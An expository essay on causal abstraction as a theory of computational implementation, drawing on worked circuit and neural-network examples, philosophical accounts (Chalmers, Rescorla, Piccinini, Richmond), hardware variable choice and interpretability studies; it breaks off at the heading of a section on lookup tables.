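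The example also exposes a problem with strong abstraction. If we hold H1 at 0 and leave H2 alone, B1 could still be 0 or 1, depending on H2, so every high-level state remains possible. Beckers and Halpern's rule therefore translates this as the empty intervention, which the equation requires to have no high-level effect. But with inputs 1, 0, 0, 0, holding H1 at 0 changes B1 from 0 to 1. Taken literally, their definition implies that the circuit is not a strong abstraction of the network, and so not a constructive one either. That seems too strict for a network built to implement the circuit. Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid the problem by permitting only low-level interventions that set whole groups.

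### States with no high-level reading

The network's variables can take any real value, but the circuit's can only be 0 or 1, so an input of 0.5 has no corresponding circuit value. Beckers and Halpern required each group's map to cover every low-level value, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow partial maps, which leave some values unmapped.

Without partial maps, we would have to claim that this network compares real numbers correctly in general, which is false. Suppose the inputs are 1, 0, 0.001 and 0. The numbers in each pair differ, so an algorithm that compared real numbers would output 1. In the network, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.001, so Y is about 0.008, which we read as C = 0. A map that covers only the inputs 0 and 1 commits us just to the claim that the network compares bits correctly. The map for B1 can likewise leave out the case where H1 and H2 are both 1, which no binary input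 produces.

Two rules limit this freedom, to stop us from simply leaving out whichever states don't match the high-level model. First, the maps must reach every high-level state and every high-level intervention, so we can't keep a single convenient run and discard the rest. Second, if a permitted intervention leads to a state that τ doesn't cover, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues count the equation as false. We can't, for instance, keep the input 0, 1, 0, 0 and leave out the hidden values it produces.

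### Chains of abstractions

People usually describe a computer at several levels, such as voltages, bits and lines of code. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that exact transformations can be chained across such levels. Suppose a middle model *M* is an exact transformation of *L* under the maps τ₁ and ω₁, and *H* is an exact transformation of *M* under τ₂ and ω₂. If we run *L* under an intervention *i* and translate the result with τ₁, we get the state that *M* reaches under ω₁(*i*). Translating that state with τ₂ gives the state that *H* reaches under ω₂(ω₁(*i*)). So *H* is an exact transformation of *L*, provided that ω₂ is defined for the interventions that ω₁ produces. For example, if the network is an abstraction of the chip that runs it, and the circuit is an abstraction of the network, then the circuit is also an abstraction of the chip.

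We can also extend the chain upwards by dropping B1 and B2 from the circuit, which leaves a coarser model with only the four inputs and the output. This model is also an abstraction of the network. A machine that implements an algorithm therefore implements coarser versions of it as well, so there is usually more than one correct answer to which computation it runs.

Some answers are still wrong. The rewired circuit, which compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, has the same coarse version as the original, but it is not a constructive abstraction of the network. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both leave every hidden unit in the network at 0, while the rewired circuit's first inner gate gives 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. No group of hidden units can therefore determine that gate's value.

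### Approximate abstraction

Few scientific models would pass an exact test. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, discuss a model of El Niño that reduces detailed maps of wind and sea temperature in the equatorial Pacific to one variable for each. It predicts the effects of wind on temperature only roughly. To measure how far off such a model is, they choose a distance *d* between high-level states and take the largest gap between the two sides of the central equation:

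**error = max over *i* of *d*(τ(Run(*L* under *i*)), Run(*H* under ω(*i*)))**

If the low-level model has background conditions, the maximum covers those as well. *H* is an approximate abstraction of *L* to within α if the error is at most α, and *H* is a τ-abstraction of *L* if the error is 0. The choice of distance depends on what the researcher cares about, so two researchers can disagree about how good the same model is.

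The largest gap may come from an intervention that nobody would make. For example, superheating one corner of a room and freezing the rest could bring its average temperature to 70°F, but heaters don't work that way. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an average error, which weights each low-level intervention by how likely someone is to use it to carry out the high-level one.

The average error and the largest error can differ considerably. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues compare ordinary addition with a high-level model that adds only multiples of ten. If we translate by rounding down to a multiple of ten, 17 + 25 = 42 becomes 40, but the high-level model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to ten or more, and 0 otherwise. This happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5 and the largest is 10.

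Approximation also makes chains of abstractions less reliable. If *H* is an exact abstraction of *L*, and we replace *H* with a model that always stays within α of it, the new model is within α of *L* too. But if we approximate the low-level model first and then abstract, a small error can grow, because low-level states that are close together may have translations that are far apart. In the matching network, an error of 0.01 in Y is enough to change C from 0 to 1.

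## How does causal abstraction become a theory of implementation?

In the thirteen-variable network, H1 and H2 handled the first pair of inputs and H3 and H4 the second because someone designed it that way. Networks that learn from data tend to spread each variable over units that also serve other variables. If implementation required constructive abstraction, a trained network could compute with B1 and B2 and still not qualify as an implementation.

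### When single units are the wrong variables

A network that computes AND shows how this can happen. It comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The inputs X1 and X2 are each 0 or 1, and with rounded weights the mechanisms are:

- H1 = 0.94 × X1 − 0.34 × X2
- H2 = 0.34 × X1 + 0.94 × X2
- O = H1 + H2 − 1.8

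We read a positive O as "true" and anything else as "false". Only the inputs 1, 1 make O positive (0.08), so the network gives the right answer every time.

The proposed algorithm copies the first input into a variable V1 and the second into V2, then outputs "true" if both are true. Suppose we match V1 with H1 and V2 with H2. On the inputs 0, 1, setting V1 to true changes the algorithm's output to true. To make the same change in the network, we set H1 to 0.60, its value on the inputs 1, 1. H2 stays at 0.94, so O is −0.26 and the network's output is still false. Under this matching, the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network.

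But 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer holds the two inputs rotated by 20°. If we rotate it back, we get two new variables, Y1 and Y2, which equal X1 and X2. When the inputs are 0 and 1, setting Y1 to 1 and leaving Y2 alone means setting H1 to 0.60 and H2 to 1.28. O is then 0.08, and the output changes to true, as the algorithm predicts. The first attempt failed because it changed only one unit when the variable was spread over both.

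The same thing happened in a network that Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained on the matching task. They found no groups of hidden units that behaved like B1 and B2, but after they rotated a hidden layer, every intervention they tested had the effect the matching circuit predicts.

### Translation and the definition

A rotation is one example of a translation, which is a one-to-one redescription of a model's states in new variables. A translation loses no information because it can always be reversed. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define the new variables' mechanisms by converting a state from the new variables to the old ones, applying all the old mechanisms once, and converting the result back.

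Intervening on a new variable may mean changing several old mechanisms at once, so the theory needs interventionals, operations that turn one causal model into another over the same variables. To construct the right interventional, we let the old mechanisms produce their values, translate these into values of the new variables, overwrite the one we want to set, and translate back. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues proved that interventionals built this way always form an intervention algebra. We can therefore set the new variables independently and in any order, as if they were separate parts.

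With this in place, Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation. An algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a system if we can first translate the system's causal model and then obtain the algorithm's model from the result by constructive abstraction. Their proposal is:

**A system implements an algorithm just if the algorithm's causal model is an abstraction-under-translation of the system's, relative to a suitable class C of translations.**

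"Just if" means "if and only if". The definition allows C to contain only linear translations, such as rotations, or every possible translation. The choice matters a great deal because Sutter's result about neural networks concerns the case where C is unrestricted.

Even then, some systems are too simple to implement a given algorithm. An earlier example compared two circuits. The first computes B1 from its two inputs, A1 and A2, and computes C from B1 and A2. The second has the same B1 gate, but a plain wire from A1 to C. If each circuit starts in an arbitrary state and all its mechanisms are applied repeatedly at once, the first can take three rounds to settle, since the inputs must settle before B1 and B1 before C. The second never needs more than two. A one-to-one redescription can't change the number of rounds. Grouping states can't help either, because both models have sixteen states,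 and grouping would leave the second with fewer than the first requires. So no translation makes the second circuit an implementation of the first.

### A second circuit for the matching task

Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a circuit where translation gives a more debatable answer. It has the same four inputs as the matching circuit, but different inner variables:

- D1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- D2 = XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), XNOR(A3, A4))
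- C = D2

D1 records whether the first pair matches. D2 is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, and C copies it. No variable records whether the second pair matches.

We can still recover that information by defining B1 as D1 and B2 as XNOR(D1, D2). Taking the XNOR with the same bit twice cancels out, so XNOR(B1, XNOR(B1, B2)) is B2. XNOR(D1, D2) therefore equals XNOR(A3, A4) on every normal run, as B2 should. The translation is one-to-one because we can recover D1 as B1 and D2 as XNOR(B1, B2). Since C copies D2, C is also XNOR(B1, B2), so the translated model is exactly the matching circuit.

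Suppose we want to set B1 to 0. D1 must be 0, because D1 is B1. B2 must keep its mechanism, XNOR(A3, A4), because an intervention on B1 should not affect B2. D2 must then be XNOR(0, XNOR(A3, A4)). The XNOR of 0 and any bit is the opposite of that bit, so D2's new mechanism is XOR(A3, A4), which gives 1 when its inputs differ. C still copies D2.

The table shows the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0:

| | D1 | D2 | C | B1 | B2 |
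|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hold D1 at 0 and change nothing else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B1 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, C is 1, which is what the matching circuit gives when B1 and B2 are both 0. Holding only D1 doesn't work because it also changes B2.

However, a fixed pair of replacements isn't quite enough, because the operation has to depend on the current mechanisms. Suppose somebody has already set B2 to 1, which makes D2's mechanism XNOR(A1, A2). Replacing that with XOR(A3, A4) would erase the earlier setting. Instead, D2's new mechanism has to be the XOR of the outputs of D1's and D2's current mechanisms. In the untouched circuit, this is XOR(A3, A4). If B2 is already set to 1, it gives 0, which is correct when B1 is 0 and B2 is 1. In practice, an experimenter who wanted to set B1 to 0 would look at D1, do nothing if it was already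 0, and otherwise change it to 0 and flip D2.

### Does the second circuit run the original algorithm?

Many people would say no. D1 has no effect on C, so cutting it out of the circuit would not change the output on any input, whereas in the matching circuit C depends on B1. The intervention on "B1" changes the output only because the experimenter also flips D2. In the AND network, by contrast, both of the units we rewrote feed into the output. If a child solved the matching task the way the second circuit does, it would seem odd to explain the child's success by saying that the child judged the second pair and compared that judgement with one about the first.

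The case for saying yes starts from the interventionist view that a causal explanation should let us work out what would happen if things were different and how to bring it about. We can use the matching circuit to answer every such question about B1, B2 and C correctly, and for each answer, some operation on the second circuit produces the predicted result. These operations are also modular, so setting B1 never disturbs B2. Geiger, Harding and Icard find it hard to see what more anyone could ask of an explanation of one precisely defined behaviour. They are inclined to accept that the second circuit implements the algorithm. They attribute the contrary intuition to a sense of what makes an explanation good, and hold that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much.

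This makes "implements" weaker than most people would expect. If an engineer said that a chip compares the two pairs separately, we would normally take that to mean that some part of the chip registers the result for the second pair. The model of the second circuit has no such part. A real chip might have one, since it has to compute D2 somehow and could do so by comparing each pair first, but that would be a reason to add variables to the model.

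### What changes from Chalmers's account

Geiger, Harding and Icard keep Chalmers's requirement that the physical system mirror the computation's causal structure, but drop his requirement that each component of the computation have its own region of the system. In the second circuit, recovering B2 requires both D1 and D2, but D1 already serves as B1. Apart from the inputs, no separate region is left for B2, so the circuit doesn't implement the algorithm by Chalmers's standard. The AND network doesn't either, if its two hidden units are the regions. Chalmers introduced components to stop systems with a clock and a dial from implementing every computation. Dropping the separate-region requirement risks allowing such trivial implementations again, but keeping it would exclude trained networks in which a rotation is enough to recover the algorithm's variables.

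Geiger, Harding and Icard also don't require a single format for computations. Chalmers redescribes every computation as a combinatorial-state automaton, and Miłkowski objects that this choice is partly arbitrary because other formalisms would serve equally well. On the newer account, a Turing machine or a Python program can count as the algorithm directly, if we can describe it as a causal model.

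The two accounts also differ in how much they are meant to support. According to *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, Chalmers uses his account to defend two theses. The first is that a computational description captures a system's causal organisation in the abstract, and the second is that mental properties depend only on that organisation. Someone can accept abstraction-under-translation as a precise version of the first thesis but reject the second.

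### A relation between two models

Chalmers's definition relates a physical system to a formal object, but abstraction-under-translation relates one causal model to another. Geiger, Harding and Icard say explicitly that we need a causal model of the brain before we can claim precisely that it implements an algorithm. The claim is then that the low-level model is right about the brain and that the algorithm is an abstraction of that model, and their definition covers only the second part.

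An example from Miłkowski shows why the first part matters. He imagines a Turing machine made of steel and rubber that is supposed to read a T or an F on a paper tape and print the other letter. Its head is so worn that it tears the paper, and no letter appears. Miłkowski uses the example against Chalmers, but it raises a similar problem for causal abstraction. If our low-level model contains only the letters and the rule for swapping them, the model implements negation perfectly, even though the physical machine doesn't. The mathematics of abstraction can't reveal this mistake, because it lies in how we modeled the hardware.

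This part of the claim is relatively easy for a neural network, because the weights and the program specify a causal model exactly, but for a brain it is a large scientific problem in itself.

### Other starting points

The philosopher Michael Rescorla thinks that matching causal structure is necessary for implementation but not sufficient. In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, he holds that a machine implements a model if and only if the model describes it accurately. He argues for this with a story about an architect who asks an engineer for an elevator that implements a simple controller. The controller has four states, since the door can be open or closed and the elevator can be on the first or second floor. The engineer delivers a box with the right buttons and a working door, but it turns a red light on or off instead of changing floors. The box goes through the same pattern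 of transitions as the controller, with the light in place of the floors. The architect fires the engineer, and Rescorla thinks she is right, because implementing this controller includes travelling between floors.

The story shows that a causal pattern alone can't settle every claim of this kind, because if we may map "light off" to "second floor", the controller is a constructive abstraction of the box. One reply is to fix in advance what the inputs and outputs stand for. Geiger, Wu and colleagues do this for neural networks, where the way people train and use the network determines how to read its inputs and outputs, and only the variables in between have to be discovered. If "second floor" has to mean the second floor, the box fails. The example has less force against variables such as B1, since the matching algorithm doesn't specify what B1 must be physically. But on this reply, some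 of the conditions come from outside the causal structure. Rescorla's condition also reappears in the claim that the low-level model describes the hardware accurately. He treats implementation as a basic notion that we can clarify but not reduce to others, and Geiger, Harding and Icard don't analyze what makes that description accurate either.

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account requires more than an accurate causal description. As Fuentes summarises it in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, a system computes only if it is a mechanism whose function is to process "vehicles" according to a rule. Vehicles are the things the mechanism operates on, and they must be medium-independent, meaning that they could be made of anything with enough distinguishable states. A mousetrap fails this condition because it has to operate on a mouse, even though people can build the trap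 itself from springs or from a laser and a cage. A device that raises one number to the power of another passes, because voltages or gears could carry the numbers.

"Function" here means a contribution to the goals of organisms. A heart's function, for example, is to pump blood, not to make a noise. Piccinini can therefore say that a planetary system doesn't compute, however well a program models it, and that a calculator that gives a wrong answer has malfunctioned. Abstraction-under-translation doesn't require a function, so the planets implement any algorithm that is an abstraction of a correct model of them. A faulty calculator implements a different algorithm, or approximately implements the intended one. This counts as a malfunction only if somebody adds a standard for what the calculator was supposed to do.

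The mechanistic conditions may not correctly separate computers from other systems. Fuentes reports Corey Maley's objection that a cylinder lock may count as medium-independent, and hence as a computer, because it responds only to the shape of a key. Other critics doubt that something described so abstractly can have a biological function. Fuentes replies that computational mechanisms are real mechanisms of a higher order, made of general components, such as logic gates, that many physical systems share. A mechanist could also combine the two accounts, using causal abstraction to determine which algorithm a system runs and keeping the condition about function to determine whether it is a computer.

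In *How Computation Explains*, Andrew Richmond argues for dropping the search for a theory of what makes a physical system compute, because computational explanations in cognitive science don't depend on one. He compares them to other cases in which scientists borrow tools from another field. Hospital teams have improved patient handovers after surgery by copying Formula 1 pit crews, and nobody needs a theory of racing cars to understand why that helps. Researchers also model traffic jams with the equations for fluids without supposing that traffic is a fluid. In the same way, ideas from computer science help neuroscientists describe the causal processes in the brain, whether or not the brain is a computer.

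Richmond thinks this removes the triviality problem too, since the problem was about the definition of a computer. He writes that a neuroscientist who claimed support for a model of memory because some mapping connected the model to the brain would be "laughed out of the lab meeting". Scientists use what they already know about synapses and neurons to decide which mappings to take seriously.

Richmond may well be right that cognitive science can do without a definition of "computer", and Geiger, Harding and Icard don't offer one. But his account relies on the idea that a good computational model captures the causal structure behind a capacity. When two models predict the same behaviour, as the two circuits for the matching task do, researchers still have to decide which one captures the brain's structure. Background knowledge will rule out many mappings, but researchers also need an account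 of what a correct mapping has to preserve. Causal abstraction is a proposal for such an account, and someone who shares Richmond's doubts about metaphysics could adopt it as a standard for good models.

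## Which physical variables should the model of the hardware contain?

One chip can have several accurate causal models, and they can lead to different conclusions about what it implements. In the second circuit for the matching task, D1 recorded whether the first pair matched, and D2 was the final answer, computed from all four inputs. Suppose an engineer examines the chip and finds that three XNOR gates produce D2. One compares A1 with A2, another compares A3 with A4, and a final gate compares their outputs. The model with D1 and D2 was accurate but left out the first two gates. If we add them as variables, we can read B1 and B2 directly from them, and the matching circuit becomes a constructive abstraction of the chip, which it wasn't under the smaller model.

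Allowing translations removes some of this dependence. If two sets of variables are one-to-one redescriptions of each other, and the definition permits every translation, both sets lead to the same verdict. But a translation can't restore a physical state that the model left out, and if the definition permits only rotations, the starting variables matter a great deal. So whoever builds the model has to decide which physical quantities to include and at which moments.

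### From voltages to bits

The 7400 is a chip that manufacturers have sold since the 1960s. It contains four NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. Data sheets for the standard version, which runs on 5 volts, give these limits:

| | Counts as 0 | No reading | Counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.8 V or less | Between 0.8 and 2.0 V | 2.0 V or more |
| Output | 0.4 V or less | Between 0.4 and 2.4 V | 2.4 V or more |

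The manufacturer guarantees that if both inputs are at 2.0 V or more, the output will be at most 0.4 V, and that if either input is at 0.8 V or less, the output will be at least 2.4 V. The output limits are stricter so that a signal can pick up 0.4 V of electrical noise on its way to the next gate without changing its bit.

We can use the input limits to map each wire's voltage to a bit. Inputs of 0.3 V and 3.1 V map to 0 and 1, and the output is typically about 3.4 V, which we read as 1. If we force the first wire to 2.6 V, both input bits are 1 and the output falls to about 0.2 V, which we read as 0. Forcing that wire to any other voltage from 2.0 V to the supply voltage would have produced the same output bit, so the map can ignore the difference between 2.6 V and 3.1 V.

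If we force the wire to 1.4 V instead, the gate still produces an output voltage, but the data sheet doesn't specify what it will be. The map is partial and doesn't assign a bit to 1.4 V, so this intervention has no translation. We therefore exclude it from the permitted interventions, and it doesn't count for or against the claim that the gate computes NAND.

However, a wire that rises from 0.2 V to 3.4 V has to pass through 1.4 V, which represents neither 0 nor 1. The gate also takes time to respond, so for up to 15 nanoseconds after both inputs become 1, the output may still be 1, which contradicts NAND. If we had to read a bit from every wire at every instant, no real gate would count as computing anything.

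Engineers solve this with a clock, a signal that switches regularly between low and high. The 7474, a storage chip from the same family, copies its input only when the clock signal rises. Its input must be steady for 20 nanoseconds before the rise and 5 nanoseconds after. The low-level model can therefore include each wire's voltage only at the moments when the clock rises. If the clock is slow enough for every gate to settle, the bits at those moments follow the gates' rules. If the 7474's input changes too close to a rise, its output can hover between the two bands, and the map may give no bit when the algorithm requires one. The chip then fails to implement the algorithm on that run, and an engineer would also call this a fault.

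### Variables that somebody could set

An intervention in a causal model is only a change of mechanism, and it may not correspond to any physical action. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) observes that reasoning with a model nevertheless seems intuitive once its variables are named after real quantities. Writers on variable choice have proposed criteria to prevent mismatches between a model's interventions and physical actions.

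One criterion is that we must be able to set each variable separately. For example, a computer's main memory stores each bit as charge on a capacitor, and the voltage across a capacitor is its charge divided by its capacitance. A model with separate variables for charge and voltage would let us double the charge while holding the voltage fixed. We can't do that without replacing the capacitor, so the model should contain only one of the two variables.

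Variables also shouldn't overlap, either logically or as part and whole. Suppose a model contains an eight-bit register (a small store inside a processor) and, as a separate variable, the register's last bit. Setting the register to 6 makes the last bit 0, so we can't also set that bit to 1. The change in the bit isn't an effect of the change in the register either, because the bit is part of the register. Dong points out in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that the usual definitions of interventions and effects don't apply to logically related variables.

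*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache et al., 2024) shows that overlap between variables causes trouble even without interventions. Its argument uses the average of several variables, but it also applies to eight wires, the number of them that are high, and a current that depends on that number plus random noise. Knowing the individual wires adds no information about the current once we know the number, and knowing the number adds none once we know the wires, because the wires determine it. The current still depends on the wires, and no causal graph represents all these facts correctly. The paper proposes a different kind of model that can hold variables from several levels, whereas causal abstraction uses a separate model for each level and connects them with a map.

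The remaining criterion is that setting a variable must have a well-defined effect. Dong attributes versions of it to Woodward and several others. Total cholesterol fails it because the effect on the heart depends on the mix of HDL and LDL. Spirtes and Scheines point out in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* that a randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem, because its results wouldn't show that the effect depended on how the experimenters had changed the total.

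An example from Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, carries over directly to hardware. Two unconnected wires each carry a bit, and the model records only whether the bits are the same or different. We can change "same" to "different" by flipping either wire. If a later gate uses only the first wire, flipping that wire can change the gate's output, but flipping the second can't. Adding either wire's bit to the model removes the ambiguity, because changing only the same/different variable must then leave that bit as it was, so we have to flip the other wire. Whether the change can affect the gate therefore depends on which bit we add.

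This kind of ambiguity is harmless when every way of setting the variable has the same effect. Ethernet cables carry a signal as the difference in voltage between two wires, and the receiver responds only to that difference, so it doesn't matter which wire we adjust. But a component attached to only one of the wires could respond differently depending on which one we adjusted. In a similar example from Spirtes and Scheines, high HDL with low LDL and low HDL with high LDL both lead to a 0.3 probability of heart disease, but they lead to different probabilities of another disease that depends only on HDL. So a variable can be suitable for studying one effect but not another.

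### Is there one right set?

These criteria exclude many bad models, but sometimes more than one good model remains. Spirtes describes two particles with positions P1 and P2, and redescribes them with the variables C = 2 × P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2 × P2. If P1 is 2 and P2 is 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes C to 3 and D to 6. But setting C to 4 while keeping D at 8 requires moving the first particle to 0 and the second to 4. An intervention on one variable in either description is an intervention on two variables in the other. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt 2016) extends this result to linear causal models in general, and explores how far a preference for simpler models, or for variables we can set, could decide between the descriptions.

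Simplicity sometimes helps us choose variables. Spirtes gives a model in which A causes B but B does not cause A. If we redescribe it with the variables 2A + B and A + 2B, each depends on the other, which seems a good reason to keep A and B.

Location can also help us choose variables. The particles are in different places, so changing C alone would require moving both at once in a coordinated way. Spirtes grants that this may make the positions the right variables here, but he doubts that the argument often applies. Inflation and economic output, he notes, don't occupy separate regions of space. The argument does apply to a chip, because its wires are in different places and an engineer can probe them one at a time. It is much weaker for the activations of a neural network, because software can overwrite a combination of units almost as easily as a single one.

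### Storage that moves and storage that is shared

A program's variables can be hard to locate in a computer even when we know every wire. Processors keep copies of recently used memory cells in a small, fast store called a cache. In many designs, the processor changes only the cached copy and updates the main memory later, when it needs the cache space for something else.

Suppose a machine has two memory cells and a cache with one slot. A tag records which cell the slot currently stands in for. The program keeps variable x at the address of cell 1 and variable y at the address of cell 2.

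| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Slot | Tag | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is in the cache | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| The machine has moved x out and y in | 9 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 7 |

In the top row, x is 9, although cell 1 still contains an old 5. If we overwrote that 5 with a 4, the program would keep using 9, and the machine would erase the 4 when it moved x back to memory. Constructive abstraction can't handle this directly because it requires separate groups of hardware variables for x and y, but the slot holds x at some times and y at others.

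We can solve the problem by redescribing the machine's state with four variables: x, y, the tag, and the out-of-date number in the cell that the tag points to. This translation is one-to-one because the tag determines where each of the other three numbers goes. A constructive abstraction can then keep x and y and drop the other two. To set x, we change the slot if the tag is 1 and cell 1 if the tag is 2. Moving data in and out of the cache changes neither x nor y, so the cache doesn't matter to a program unless the program depends on timing.

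Registers raise the opposite difficulty, because one register holds the values of many program variables in turn. Suppose a game loads the score, 50, into a register, adds 10 and stores the result. It then loads the number of lives, 4, into the same register, subtracts 1 and stores that. Normally the score becomes 60 and the number of lives becomes 3. If we hold the register at 7 throughout, both become 7. If we set it to 7 just once, right after the addition, the score becomes 7 but the number of lives still becomes 3. As with Bea's decision in Icard's program, one name covers several moments, so the low-level model needs a separate variable for the register at each moment.

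### Clocks and power supplies

If somebody stops a computer's clock or cuts its power, every later bit changes or disappears. The clock and the power supply are therefore causes, by the interventionist test, of almost everything the computer does, yet no sorting algorithm has a variable for either. The natural solution is to treat them as background conditions. The claim about the 7400 then becomes that it computes NAND while its supply voltage stays between 4.75 and 5.25 V, the range its data sheet recommends.

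We can leave the supply voltage out of the low-level model only if it stays constant. When many gates switch at once, it may dip, and voltages all over the chip shift together. A model without the supply voltage would represent those shifts as unrelated and predict voltages incorrectly. In that case we should add it to the low-level model, but the high-level model can still omit it if the dips are too small to change any bits.

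### A chip with nothing hidden

An experimenter with complete access to a machine might hope to find the right variables by intervening everywhere. Geiger and colleagues imagine such access to a brain, and note that researchers often already have it to artificial neural networks. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this approach on a chip that engineers already understand.

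Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and other early home computers. Another team had worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors from microscope images. The simulation gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire while the chip started up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording copied a method from neuroscience, where researchers study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

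| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

The 186 transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and Jonas and Kording call the finding grossly misleading. Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude from it that some were "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording's other analyses had similar problems. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of those shown in the paper had a direct role in setting it. A statistical method that summarised the activity of all the transistors with six signals picked out the clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Both are real variables, but finding them revealed little about how the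 chip processes information.

The interventions were also crude. Each forced one transistor into one state, and the only result recorded was whether a picture appeared. Several transistors together determine a bit inside an adder, so forcing one of them on may not correspond to setting any bit. *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, from Stanford University, points out that neuroscientists also stimulate small groups of neurons selected by function, and Jonas and Kording didn't try the equivalent on the chip. Jonas and Kording's study therefore shows that thousands of precise interventions can fail to reveal the right variables when the experimenter has no idea which transistors belong together, but not that every series of experiments would fail. They say that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have looked for them, and that a correct hypothesis about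 its structure would have been fairly easy to test. Causal abstraction provides a test of that kind, but it doesn't supply the hypothesis.

### From chip to network to algorithm

Engineers understand the 6502 as a series of levels. Transistors form NAND gates, gates form one-bit adders, and one-bit adders form an adder for whole bytes. When a chip runs a neural network, there are more levels above these. A group of bits encodes a number, which is the activation of one of the network's "neurons". The activation occupies some storage for a moment, and the chip may then use the same storage for another neuron, so the neuron isn't a part of the chip.

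When researchers claim that a network implements an algorithm, their low-level model is normally the network, which is already an abstraction of the hardware. To make the same claim about the chip, they need a valid abstraction from voltages to bits, from bits to numbers, from numbers to the network, and from the network to the algorithm. Abstractions compose, so if all four hold, the chip implements the algorithm too.

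A chip can fail to implement the network it is meant to run, because chips store numbers with limited precision. The network that implemented the matching circuit had two weights of −0.99, and with −1 it would have given the same output for every input. The standard 16-bit format stores −0.99 as about −0.9902, which is close enough. But in a common 8-bit format, with three bits for the fraction, the nearest available number is −1. A chip that stored the weights that way would not implement the matching circuit, even though the network as specified does.

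A compiler, the software that turns a program into instructions for the chip, can also remove variables. In the AND network, the hidden units H1 and H2 were weighted sums of the inputs, and the output was H1 + H2 − 1.8. A compiler could combine these two steps into 1.28 × X1 + 0.60 × X2 − 1.8. The output would be the same, but the chip would never compute H1 or H2, so an experimenter could not overwrite them. An experiment on the hidden units of the uncompiled network would then be evidence about that network but not about the chip running the compiled version.

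Some theories of consciousness don't let us replace the physical hardware with a more abstract description. Integrated information theory, for example, ties consciousness to the causal structure of the hardware, whatever network the hardware simulates.

### Does the observer choose the answer?

If people choose the low-level model, their interests seem to affect what a machine computes, which was Searle's complaint. Franklin-Hall (2014) raises a related objection in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, arguing that Woodward's account of explanation doesn't effectively constrain the choice of variables and so can't show that high-level explanations are sometimes the best ones. Dong, who works within the interventionist approach, calls variable choice "a highly pragmatic issue", because a set of variables that suits one study may not suit another.

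Our interests determine which question we ask, but the answer depends on the machine's physical behaviour. Suppose we read every voltage below 3 V on the 7400 as 0. Inputs of 0.2 V and 0.2 V and inputs of 2.5 V and 2.5 V then both count as 0 and 0, but the output is about 3.4 V in the first case and 0.2 V in the second. The same input bits lead to different output bits, so under this reading the gate doesn't compute NAND or any other function of two bits.

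Two people can also choose different models of a chip and both be right. For example, one may describe its transistors and the other the network it runs. Franklin-Hall's objection is about which explanation is best, but a claim of implementation can be true whatever the answer.

The reply still leaves a difficulty for anyone who wants a single answer to what a system computes. Kanai and Ma, who hope to base consciousness on computational structure, require that the grouping of physical states into computational states follow real distinctions in the system, meaning distinctions that affect how it responds to perturbation. This excludes the 3 V threshold. But voltages, bits and bytes all meet the requirement, so a theory that ties consciousness to only one of these levels needs a further reason for choosing it.

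## Can a lookup table implement an algorithm?

A device can answer every question correctly without working anything out if someone has stored the answers in advance. Most people would say that such a lookup table doesn't run the algorithm that produced its answers. Under causal abstraction, whether it does depends on how we model the table.

### Two ways to add three digits

Let x, y and z be digits from 0 to 9. One algorithm for adding them computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z. Another computes W = y + z and then outputs x + W. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses the first algorithm as a hypothesis about how a neural network might add three numbers, since a person might add them that way.

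The two algorithms are input-output equivalent, which means that they give the same output for every input, here all 1,000 of them. Interventional equivalence is stricter. It requires matching results under every permitted intervention, including interventions on the variables inside. The inputs 1, 2, 3 show the difference:

| | Left-first | Right-first |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | S = 3, output 6 | W = 5, output 6 |
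| Inner variable held at 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 9 = 10 |

Holding S at 9 overrides x and y but leaves z in play. Holding W at 9 overrides y and z and leaves x.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used differences of this kind to study how a language model adds. They trained GPT-2 small, an early model with twelve layers, until it perfectly added three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. They then searched each layer for something they could overwrite as if it were x + y, y + z or x + z. Up to layer 4, the network still held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only the total. In between, x + y fitted better than the other two pairs, though never perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues think this is probably because GPT-2 has no access to z while it processes y. They also tested the hypothesis that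 a layer holds the total. It passed every test at every layer, but they call it trivial because it doesn't specify any intermediate steps.

### Block's table

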